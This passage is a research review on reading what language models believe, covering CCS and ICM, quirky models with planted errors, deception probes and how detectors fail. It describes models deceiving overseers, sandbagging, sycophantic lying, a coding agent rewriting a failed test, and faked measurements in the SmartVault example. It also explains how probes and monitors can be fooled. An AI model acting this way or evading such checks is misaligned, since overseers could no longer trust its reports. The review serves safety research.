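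Christiano argued that adding whatever labels researchers have can only make a method more likely to work. He thought leaving them out was useful mainly as a check. If a probe performs well only when trained with labels, researchers should suspect that it has fitted the labels rather than the model's knowledge. Burns largely agreed about checking, but he aimed to do more than find a simple direction. He hoped to list enough properties of truth that only the truth would satisfy them all, and he doubted that human oversight would help much with that.

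Burns and Christiano also read the 2022 results differently. Burns was surprised that a method using unlabelled activations could compete with prompting at all. Christiano was not surprised that a network would cleanly represent something close to its own output, so he was more interested in how much CCS improved on prompting. He estimated that it covered about half the distance from prompting to the probe trained with labels. In the published averages, it covered about a quarter of the distance from calibrated prompting, or 40% from uncalibrated prompting. Neither thought the labelled probe perfectly measured what the models knew, because labels can also teach a probe what the task is.

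### Other features that obey the same rule

Logical consistency is not enough to single out truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS often learned to detect the word "not". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that for any yes-or-no feature of a question, there is a probe that follows this feature and has a CCS loss of zero.

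A probe could track whether a question contains a digit. If it does, the probe would give 1 to the version ending in "yes" and 0 to the version ending in "no", and if it doesn't, the probe would do the reverse.

| Question | $p(\text{yes})$ | $p(\text{no})$ | Loss | Probe's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Are fish mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
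| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The probabilities always add up to 1 and are never in doubt, so the loss can't be improved. The answers are right half the time, and reversing the sign leaves them right half the time. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Whatever loss a probe has, another probe with exactly the same loss follows any other feature one cares to name. (This proof uses a slightly corrected version of the loss that treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically.)

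The theorems prove that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues note that training may not find them. A linear probe may not even be able to express them. It could follow the digit feature only if the activations contained a signal combining "there is a digit" with "the last word is yes", and a network has no obvious reason to compute one. Still, because such probes exist, a low loss is not in itself a reason to think a probe has found knowledge. Among the features a probe can express, the one it finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations, and a researcher needs a separate reason to expect that feature to be truth.

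Farquhar and colleagues then showed that prominent features can make label-free methods fail. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt asking whether a film review was positive. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of every label-free method fell to 50%. Two simple clustering methods had learned to tell the words apart, as had CCS in a substantial number of runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

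Nobody would add such words to real data, so the next experiment used a prompt that introduced Alice, an expert with whom everyone agrees, and gave her opinion of each review. Her opinions were random. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. The probes still may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same score by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

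In a third experiment, the prompts included no opinion about the text being classified. Their worked examples showed Alice naming each text's topic correctly, except when the text was about a company. She got those wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while the clustering methods mostly stayed accurate. Two CCS probes trained on the same data with the same loss could therefore disagree on every text about a company, and an overseer without labels would have no way to choose between them.

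These results bear only indirectly on Burns's first hypothesis, because he expected a model to represent, say, Bill Gates's opinion only if the prompt mentioned him, and the prompts in these experiments did mention Alice. But an overseer's prompts will often contain someone's opinion. An operator's note that the vault looks secure would have the same effect as Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues also reject the hypothesis, since representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. They expect extra tests of logical consistency to help only against crude distractions like the banana, because a well-simulated person's beliefs will be consistent too.

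An ordinary probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information was present in the activations, but the label-free methods had found something else.

### Why it had worked at all

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS usually gives the same answers as principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. PCA is applied to the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair and doesn't use the rule that probabilities should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues had already reported 70.1% accuracy for this method, against 71.2% for CCS.

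In a retrospective review, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan took this as good evidence that most of the performance came from the contrast pairs. Two texts that differ only in their last word produce activations that differ in few ways, and after normalisation removes the word itself, truth is often the largest remaining difference. The consistency loss, which was supposed to be the key idea, contributed little.

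Chan's other main complaint was that Burns and colleagues chose the sign by keeping whichever of the two assignments scored better on the test questions. CCS could therefore never score below 50%, while some of the methods it was compared with could. This gave CCS a small advantage and weakened the claim that it used no labels. Chan believed the results would broadly hold up under a fairer comparison, though he had not run one. He was not a specialist in probing and had not fully worked through Farquhar and colleagues' proofs.

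He still rated the work highly. He had expected CCS to fail, and he credited Burns with showing that a simple experiment could make progress on a problem many people had treated as purely theoretical. In hindsight, he did not think the original method was a particularly promising way to learn what a model knows, and he suspected that models contain no single "truth" direction. He thought only measurements could show how close a linear direction comes to the truth in practice.

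Later researchers tried to repair the normalisation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS removes the most prominent difference within a contrast pair, the final word, and then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. Cluster-norm sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the "Banana" prompts and the "Shed" prompts form two clusters, subtracting each cluster's own averages should remove the effect of the random word, just as CCS removes the effect of "yes" and "no". The method removes a distraction only if the clustering detects it, and it does not establish that what remains is what the model believes.

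### From activations to outputs

Burns's own research soon moved away from probes. By 2023 he was at OpenAI, where he led experiments on *weak-to-strong generalisation*. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, with mistakes. The researchers train a much larger model on those labels and see whether it copies the mistakes or draws on its own better knowledge. They measured the result as the share of the gap it closed:

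$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 75% after learning from the small model's labels but would have scored 90% with correct labels, the large model has closed half the gap.

The large models did consistently better than their supervisors. With labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, after the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded it for being confident even when it disagreed with its supervisor. It recovered much less of its full ability when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The researchers acknowledged that the real problem differs in an important way. Little in GPT-4's training would have made it good at predicting a small model's mistakes,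 but a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human ones, and could then become a human simulator.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Anthropic that included Burns, returned to using no labels. It introduced *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), in which a model labels a set of examples itself and is then trained on those labels. ICM looks for labels that fit together. It scores a complete set of labels by its *mutual predictability*, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others.

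Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to each of three claims' labels, given the other two labels. The score is the sum of the log probabilities, $3 \ln 0.9 \approx -0.32$. If reversing one label lowers its probability to 0.2 and the others' to 0.7 each, the score drops to $\ln 0.2 + 2 \ln 0.7 \approx -2.32$. Labels that all follow one concept, such as whether the arithmetic is right, score better than labels that mix several.

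Calling every claim true would also be very predictable. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions, using simple rules such as that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{mutual predictability} - \text{number of contradictions}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. At each step it gives an example the label the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on it also keeps some changes that make the score worse, so as not to get stuck with the initial guesses.

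Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones on school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. They were better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good, so they repeated the work on copies of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them independently reproduced it with different code.

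ICM uses the probabilities a model gives to text, which Burns avoided in 2022 because they reflect what people would say. Two results suggest that this is less of an obstacle than he feared. One is on questions about misconceptions, where a popular answer is wrong and a method that followed popular opinion would do badly. In the other test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time and ICM 80%, the same as training on the correct labels, so ICM was evidently not limited to what those annotators could see. However, it could still be following well-informed opinion on the first task, and the second draws on a skill at recognising patterns, which is quite different from a belief that the model might have a reason to conceal.

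The team also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant, using a reward model that had learned from ICM's labels. On average it matched a version trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where a reward model has to recognise correct answers and not just agreeable ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2025 summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, had reported a clearer win for an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another Claude model did the scoring in both cases, so the results reflect that model's preferences rather than how often each assistant told the truth.

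Because of how it works, ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. This again raises the question of whether the most prominent concept is the truth.

### Three tests from 2026

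In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets make these methods look better than they are. In those sets, truth tends to be the most prominent feature, about half the statements are true, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, PCA, several kinds of prompting, and a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. In place of ICM, they tested a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy elsewhere. It feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples over several rounds.

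To test prominence, they used politicians' statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, and specified in the prompt which of the two the methods should find. Most methods did well at finding political leaning and badly at finding accuracy, since political leaning was the more prominent feature whichever one the prompt specified. On mathematics problems, the most damaging distraction was a character who agreed with one of the solutions, much as Alice had agreed or disagreed with a review. It affected a wider range of methods than Farquhar and colleagues had tested.

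The second problem is that an overseer may have almost no examples of what the method is supposed to catch, as with a vault that has never been robbed. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and tested whether they could pick out malicious ones. Normalisation can make one-sided data a problem for a method like CCS. If "yes" were the right answer to every training question in the earlier example, every "yes" activation would be 5 and every "no" activation −5. Subtracting each group's average would leave only zeros, removing the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words.

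The third test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no right answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. No method was reliable across the three tests.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combines label-free training on the hard cases with labelled training on easy ones, in the hope that the label-free training will find the prominent concepts and the labelled training will exclude the irrelevant ones. The other trains several label-free predictors and combines them, in the hope that at least one predicts truth. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably. As in 2022, when a label-free probe's direction could be read either way, the researchers used the correct labels to choose the reading with the higher AUROC, which an overseer without labels could not have done.

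## Probes trained where the answers are known

An ordinary probe trained on correct labels found the right answers where Farquhar and colleagues' label-free methods failed. This suggests the simpler plan of training a probe on statements people can label and relying on it for statements they can't. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. The labels alone cannot justify the plan, because a probe that tracks what people would accept as true fits them just as well. The plan works only if training happens to find the direction for truth, and researchers can check that only in cases where they have information beyond the labels.

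Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave the plan some early support in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which reported that language models encode the truth of simple statements along a direction in activation space. They favoured a *difference in means* probe, whose weights are the average activations of true statements minus those of false statements. If these averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the weights are (2, −1). Ordinary training instead adjusts the weights to fit the labels as closely as possible, and may pick up accidental patterns in the training statements. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means carried over better to new data and gave them better control over the model.

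Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested that control by reflecting activations. For an activation $h$, an average activation $\mu$ and a probe direction $w$ of length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - 2\,\big((h - \mu)\cdot w\big)\,w$$

If the average is (1, 0) and the direction is (1, 0), reflection turns the activation (3, 2) into (−1, 2). The first coordinate moves from 2 above the average to 2 below it, and the second stays the same. Reflecting along the difference in means affected the models' answers far more than using directions found by two other training methods. This is some evidence that the models use what the probe reads, as Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. However, the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes generalised best.

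### Alice and Bob

The study mainly aimed to test the whole plan on models with planted errors. Mallen and colleagues trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high.

| Claim | The model's answer for Alice | The model's answer for Bob |
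|---|---|---|
| 31 + 46 = 77 | True | False |
| 31 + 46 = 87 | False | True |
| 31 + 46 = 74 | False | False |

In one of the eleven other tasks, Bob assumes a region's largest city is its capital. In another, he considers a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. The researchers used eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, for each of the twelve tasks, which gave them 96 "quirky" models.

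The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an overseer who can label only easy cases, where the model tells the truth, and wants to know the truth in hard cases, where it doesn't. A probe could do well on Alice's questions by detecting either that a claim is correct or that the model is about to call it correct. On Bob's questions, these two methods give different results. Probes on late layers sometimes matched the model's output, but probes on middle layers usually still identified the correct answer when the model gave Bob's.

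An overseer would have to choose the layer without labels for Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore compared layers using only the kind of question the probes were trained on, and took the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing reached 95% of the maximum across layers.

As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers measured how much of a gap each probe closed, here in AUROC. The floor is 0.53, the score of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers. The ceiling is 0.87, the score of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the researchers no longer limited training to easy questions and testing to hard ones. The 75% is an average across tasks, with results ranging from 40% on science questions to 92% on product reviews,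 excluding two tasks whose floor and ceiling were too close together for the share to mean much.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, and 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. Its supposed advantage, the ability to learn from unlabelled examples, therefore didn't help.

Mallen and colleagues also tried *anomaly detection*, which aims to warn the overseer that an answer is suspect without supplying the right one. They recorded the probes' readings at every layer for each of Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's readings were from the usual pattern. With a single reading, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average, so if the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a reading of 4 is four standard deviations away. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC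 of 0.95. Bob's name appears in every task, but the scores were lower on three tasks where the models' answers for Bob and for Alice differed less. This suggests that the detectors responded at least partly to the change in behaviour, and not only to an unfamiliar name.

### What planted errors leave out

These experiments show that a model can still represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe trained on easy questions can find the right answer. But the researchers had trained the models to answer the same kinds of question correctly for Alice as well as to make Bob's mistakes. A model that picks up its evaluators' mistakes in ordinary training may never have needed to represent the truth in a form that a probe can find.

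The labels also made the task easier than the SmartVault problem. Alice and Bob disagree about easy sums as well as hard ones, so a probe that followed Bob's rule would have failed in training. In the SmartVault problem, the human simulator gives the right answer to every training question. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can distinguish the truth from what the model is about to say, but not from what the labelers would believe.

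When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers, the probes tended to keep following Bob's rule on Alice's prompts, even though the model answered those prompts correctly. The models represented both the mistaken answer and the correct one, and the labels determined which one a probe found. If human labelers made the same mistakes as Bob, a probe trained on their labels would probably report Bob's answers even when the model answered correctly.

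Mallen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might always use the same untruthful method, one that differs from the truth only on questions people can't check. The model would then have no separate truthful mode for a probe to learn from, and no change of mode for an anomaly detector to detect.

### From false statements to deception

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, moved from probes for true statements to probes for *strategic deception*. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes the Apollo probe as a logistic regression trained on factual claims, using the activation at every word. The training data pairs simple statements with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest.

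The tests were much more complex than the training data. They used the model's own responses in situations that encouraged it to lie, including role-play, *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test of ability) and insider trading. In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information.

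Kumar (2026) notes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes of this general kind have AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but are very fragile when the data change.

A probe can even score well without access to the deceiving model. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe detected falsification by Gemini agents with an AUROC of 0.979, although it read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts. The probe caught only 18.9% of cases when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%. It must have detected signs of falsification that another model could pick up from the transcripts, rather than reading what Gemini believed. Those signs may be useful to an overseer, but they don't reveal anything Gemini has hidden.

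### New topics, formats and kinds of lie

Probes can still work on some kinds of statements they weren't trained on. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on single facts also worked when the researchers joined two facts with "and" or "or". They did better with "and", possibly because "or" was harder for the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to interpret.

The format of a conversation can matter more. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that a truth direction carried over well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding the same key phrase to the end of every conversation helped a lot. Mallen and colleagues had seen something similar with Mistral 7B, where varying the wording of the prompts reduced the average share of the gap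 recovered from 63% to 41%, mostly because the label-free methods failed. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought it back up to 61%.

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of cases, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. These probes generalized much better than Levinstein and Herrmann's did when the only change was the word "not", perhaps partly because the new training statements included many forms of negation.

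The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a message from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the user may have changed the model's mind. A person can honestly defer to a physics professor on a physics question, and if the model did the same, a probe that classed its new answer as true would be right. The model switched more often when it had been less confident, which is consistent with both persuasion and a desire to please. One version kept only questions where the model had given its first answer a probability above 50%, which makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

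Another test on which the probes scored about 0.55 is even harder to interpret. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted its *true* statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would class those statements as true and score close to 0, while one that followed the user's expectations would score close to 1. The probes they tested didn't reliably do either.

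A probe trained on all the types of lie, including sycophantic answers, did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some general truth directions and others that apply only to particular subjects, and that training on one subject can find a mixture of the two. This would explain why some researchers report a universal truth direction and others report that probes fail on new subjects. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its results don't show how it would do on a new kind, which an overseer needs to know. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

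They also found that the model might not use the general direction. Pushing a smaller Llama model's activations along directions for particular subjects mostly made it slightly favour correct answers over incorrect ones, while pushing them along the general direction had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a combination of the specific ones, useful for monitoring but not for changing what a model does. The general direction is the one an overseer would most like to read, but these results give it the weakest case for counting as a belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use.

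In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used an Apollo-style recipe and found that their best universal probe raised AUROC by only 0.032. Matching a probe to each type of deception would have raised it by 0.108, though they calculated this after seeing the results. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and use a probe for each. This is sensible advice for known threats, but an overseer can't follow it for a kind of deception nobody has thought of.

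The amount of training data seems to matter less than what it contains. One of the earlier probes that failed von Klinski and colleagues' checks was trained on 129,776 responses, while the probe that passed was trained on elementary facts and a few deliberate conflicts between truth and instructions. Each conflict that researchers think to include rules out one wrong direction the probe could have learned.

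### From a model to its successor

Developers replace models often, and an overseer would like to reuse a working probe on the new model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a *distilled* model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, so the study doesn't directly test whether a probe for truth or deception would transfer.

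The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors. Even so, AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent one. A little trigonometry shows why the rotation need not do much damage. If the direction turns by 30° and nothing else changes, the old probe still registers

$$\cos 30° \approx 0.87$$

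of the distance between the two groups. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of it.

A probe can keep working after the change and still be detecting something superficial. On the independent prompts, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. Truth probes may also be less reliable for some kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues infer that chat training moves the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of other falsehoods. If so, a successor could keep the same direction for ordinary facts but represent sycophantic answers differently.

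Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a partial theory of when a probe should have a counterpart in another model. They prove, under some standard assumptions, that if two models give identical outputs, their final-layer activations differ only by a reversible linear change of coordinates and a shift, so every linear probe on one model has an equivalent on the other. The theorem covers only the final layer, though, and the quirky models' middle layers were the best place to look for an answer that differed from the output.

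### How to score a belief detector

To score a detector of hidden beliefs, researchers need cases where they know what a model believes without relying on its answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks such cases. It focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create false beliefs to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example as strategic deception therefore requires knowing what the model believes and wants, neither of which anyone can observe directly.

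Animals can mislead without intending to deceive. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. Habit is the better explanation if it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts because of what an opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues put the dog in the same category as models trained to give wrong answers to a user with a particular name. The quirky models' mistakes for Bob look much the same. A detector might catch such habits but miss planned deception, or the reverse.

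Researchers often infer what a model believes by asking it about the subject in a neutral setting and assuming that the belief stays the same elsewhere. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Under normal questioning, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen, and they found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. The claim would ordinarily count as a lie because it contradicts what Gemini says without that prompt. They think the prompt more likely changed what the model believed, in which case a perfect lie detector would call the claim honest and be marked wrong.

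Prompts from the MASK benchmark had a different effect. In one, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described its posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to being Gemini. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience, so it is unclear whether such a response should count as deception. The insider-trading scenario has the same problem, because the model may regard Alpha's manager as another character.

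In another example, the user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that the right answer would help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. The wrong letter seems to have been a way to refuse within the rules, since a model trying to deceive the user would probably not have disclosed it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* tests its probes on similar kinds of lie, in which a model contradicts its usual description of itself or changes an answer after the user states a harmful purpose. Some of those labels could be wrong for the same reasons, though models may differ in how they behave in the same setting.

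Wrong labels can make a good detector look worse than a bad one. Suppose that one in five of the "lies" in a test is really honest role-play. A perfect lie detector scores the genuine lies above every honest statement, but it ranks the mislabelled ones above an honest statement only about half the time. Its AUROC is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

A detector that merely recognised the prompts used to produce the lies would score 1.

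Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to look for statements the model believes to be false, without asking whether it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes. Another is to use the model's chain of thought, as Cooney did to verify hidden beliefs. An explicit statement of intent to deceive is usually enough to label an example from today's models, but a test built only from such examples can't show whether a detector works when a model omits its intentions from its written reasoning. Implanting a belief doesn't help much either, because researchers must then find out whether the model adopted it, which again requires knowing what the model believes.

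They are more hopeful about agents that act as well as talk. If a coding agent reports that a program works and then quietly rewrites the test the program had failed, its action is evidence about what it believed. Even then, the agent may have no single representation of deception for a probe to find. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, without representing that idea anywhere, because each attack emerges from its search through possible moves. Deception could emerge from planning in a similar way.

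Researchers can avoid labelling beliefs by scoring a detector against what happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) does this for the kind of problem the SmartVault illustrates, where someone makes the measurements look good without achieving the outcome they are supposed to measure. As Mallen and colleagues describe the set-up, researchers train a model on several imperfect indicators of an outcome. They then train a detector only on examples where the indicators are right, and test whether it can predict the outcome when the indicators are wrong.

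Nobody teaches the model the true outcome, so a success would be more convincing than one with a quirky model. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the model may never have worked out what happened, leaving no knowledge for the detector to find. For this reason, Mallen and colleagues regard the benchmarks as a less close analogy to overseeing a capable model. The benchmark paper recommends also training a model that chooses actions. In the vault example, this would show whether a search for plans that satisfy the detector finds bad plans that it misses, which no fixed set of examples can show.

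## The jobs alignment plans give to a belief reader

A belief reader is any method, probe or otherwise, for finding out what a model takes to be true. One that overlooks a bad plan once in a thousand times may be useless for choosing plans, because a search through enough of them will turn up the ones it overlooks. It could still be very useful for deciding which of a model's replies a person should check. The reliability a belief reader needs depends on its job, and published alignment plans suggest at least five jobs:

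- vetoing an action before the system carries it out
- giving a judge more evidence about an answer
- grading answers during training
- auditing a model before release
- watching a model in use

### Vetoing a plan

In the SmartVault example, the belief reader is the reporter, which vetoes a plan by answering that the diamond will be gone. One honest answer per plan is enough. Christiano and colleagues point out that people don't need to know how a thief would fake the camera picture, or anything else about the AI's mental state.

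This job is demanding because the reporter has to be right about whichever plan the AI's search selects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI considers a million plans, that 10,000 of them fake the picture, and that the reporter catches 99.9% of those. Ten bad plans get through. If a faked picture can look better than any real one, the search will choose one of the ten, so the reporter's average accuracy hardly matters.

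Wrongly rejecting a good plan does much less harm than accepting a bad one. Even if the reporter rejected half of the good plans, plenty would remain, so the overseer can reject any plan for which the reporter's answer shows doubt. This only helps if the reporter's answers show some doubt about the bad plans, which a human simulator's answers would not.

### Whether plain factual questions are enough

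Most decisions are harder to judge than the safety of a diamond. The question "Will this plan be good for humanity?" involves values as well as facts, and nobody could say what the correct answer is. In an appendix to the SmartVault report, Christiano and colleagues argue that overseers may never need to ask an AI such a question.

They call their more modest aim *narrow elicitation*. It covers questions that people already understand and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knew what was going on. The AI would not have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

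The argument is that people don't have to decide now what a good distant future looks like. They can decide later if AI systems keep them safe and leave them room to become wiser. It is usually clear whether people are safe. If a plan leads to a case where it is unclear whether they are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the overseer can reject the plan without settling that case.

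The important questions are about why things look good. A video that appears to show people going about their lives might be accurate, but the camera might instead be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling their neurons. In the last three cases, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look normal. The reporter has to distinguish these cases from the ordinary one, but it doesn't have to describe what happened.

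Christiano and colleagues give the example of a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, usually because nothing has happened to it. If someone has swapped it for an identical chair, "nothing has happened to it" is plainly false, even if they did so by means nobody understands. That claim is also false if someone has replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, though people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair.

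They propose a chain of delegation to get from these facts to a decision. You compare the people you might be tomorrow under different plans, use the reporter to learn what happened to each, and choose one to decide on your behalf. For example, you might prefer the version of yourself who got dinner to the one who missed it. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and after many steps the AI picks the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like. The AI can do this without predicting their opinions in detail, by keeping people safe, gaining resources and influence for them, and waiting until they know what they want.

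This assumes that people are fairly easy to protect while the AI gains influence, and that everyone in the chain reasons sensibly. Small mistakes could add up over many steps. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk without AI, because the choices they make now shape who they will be when they make later ones.

Subtle manipulation is a harder problem. Suppose you watch a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to be full of paperclips, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making them. You are alive, healthy and happy, so an honest reporter would have no harm to report. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish ordinary chance from a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand.

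Their tentative remedy is to compare futures that would have looked equally good to you in advance. In nearly all the futures where you watched a different advert, you would think a world of paperclips was bad, so the AI should give little weight to the one future in which you like it. But this requires the AI to answer questions about things that never happened, which may be an unsolved problem. The majority can also be wrong. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, most of the futures compared would contain mad people, so the AI would also need to favour conditions like those humans are adapted to.

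If the argument is right, a belief reader only needs to cover plain factual statements of the kind researchers already use to train truth probes. It would still have to be reliable on plans designed by a capable AI, and the overseer would need some other protection against manipulation.

### Giving a judge more evidence

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) combined amplification and debate with "transparency tools", methods for inspecting a model's internals. A probe is a simple example.

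In Hubinger's version of amplification, a person helped by an earlier copy of the model regularly inspects the new one for signs of deception. This overseer is at least as capable as anything the new model was trained to imitate. Hubinger notes that the new model could still become more capable than what it imitates, and that even a weaker model might hide deception more easily than the overseer can detect it. If the inspections are too far apart, a model that has become deceptive may have time to hide the signs.

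He suggests that overseers could look for *myopia* instead. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what the person it assists would say, without considering the consequences. It would have no reason to deceive anyone for a later advantage, and myopia may be easier to verify than the absence of deception. The overseer would then check how the model makes decisions and would not need to know its beliefs about the world.

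In his version of debate, each debater can inspect the other's internals and show the judge what it finds. This might help with knowledge that nobody can explain step by step. A debater who thinks the diamond is gone may be unable to cite any fact about the vault that the judge can check, but it could show that its opponent's activations represent the pedestal as empty. The judge would then need a reason to trust the tool that read those activations, instead of an explanation of the theft.

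Hubinger saw two difficulties. The debater who answers second has to defend a position it may not believe, so a lie detector would keep flagging it for doing what the game requires. Debaters also need to practise catching deception on deceptive models, which developers want to avoid creating.

A lie detector could also help a judge when there is no debate. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* distinguishes detectors that work only on a model's own statements from those that also work on statements someone else has written for it. With the second kind, an overseer could add a follow-up question, write the model's answer, and check whether the detector classifies that answer as a lie.

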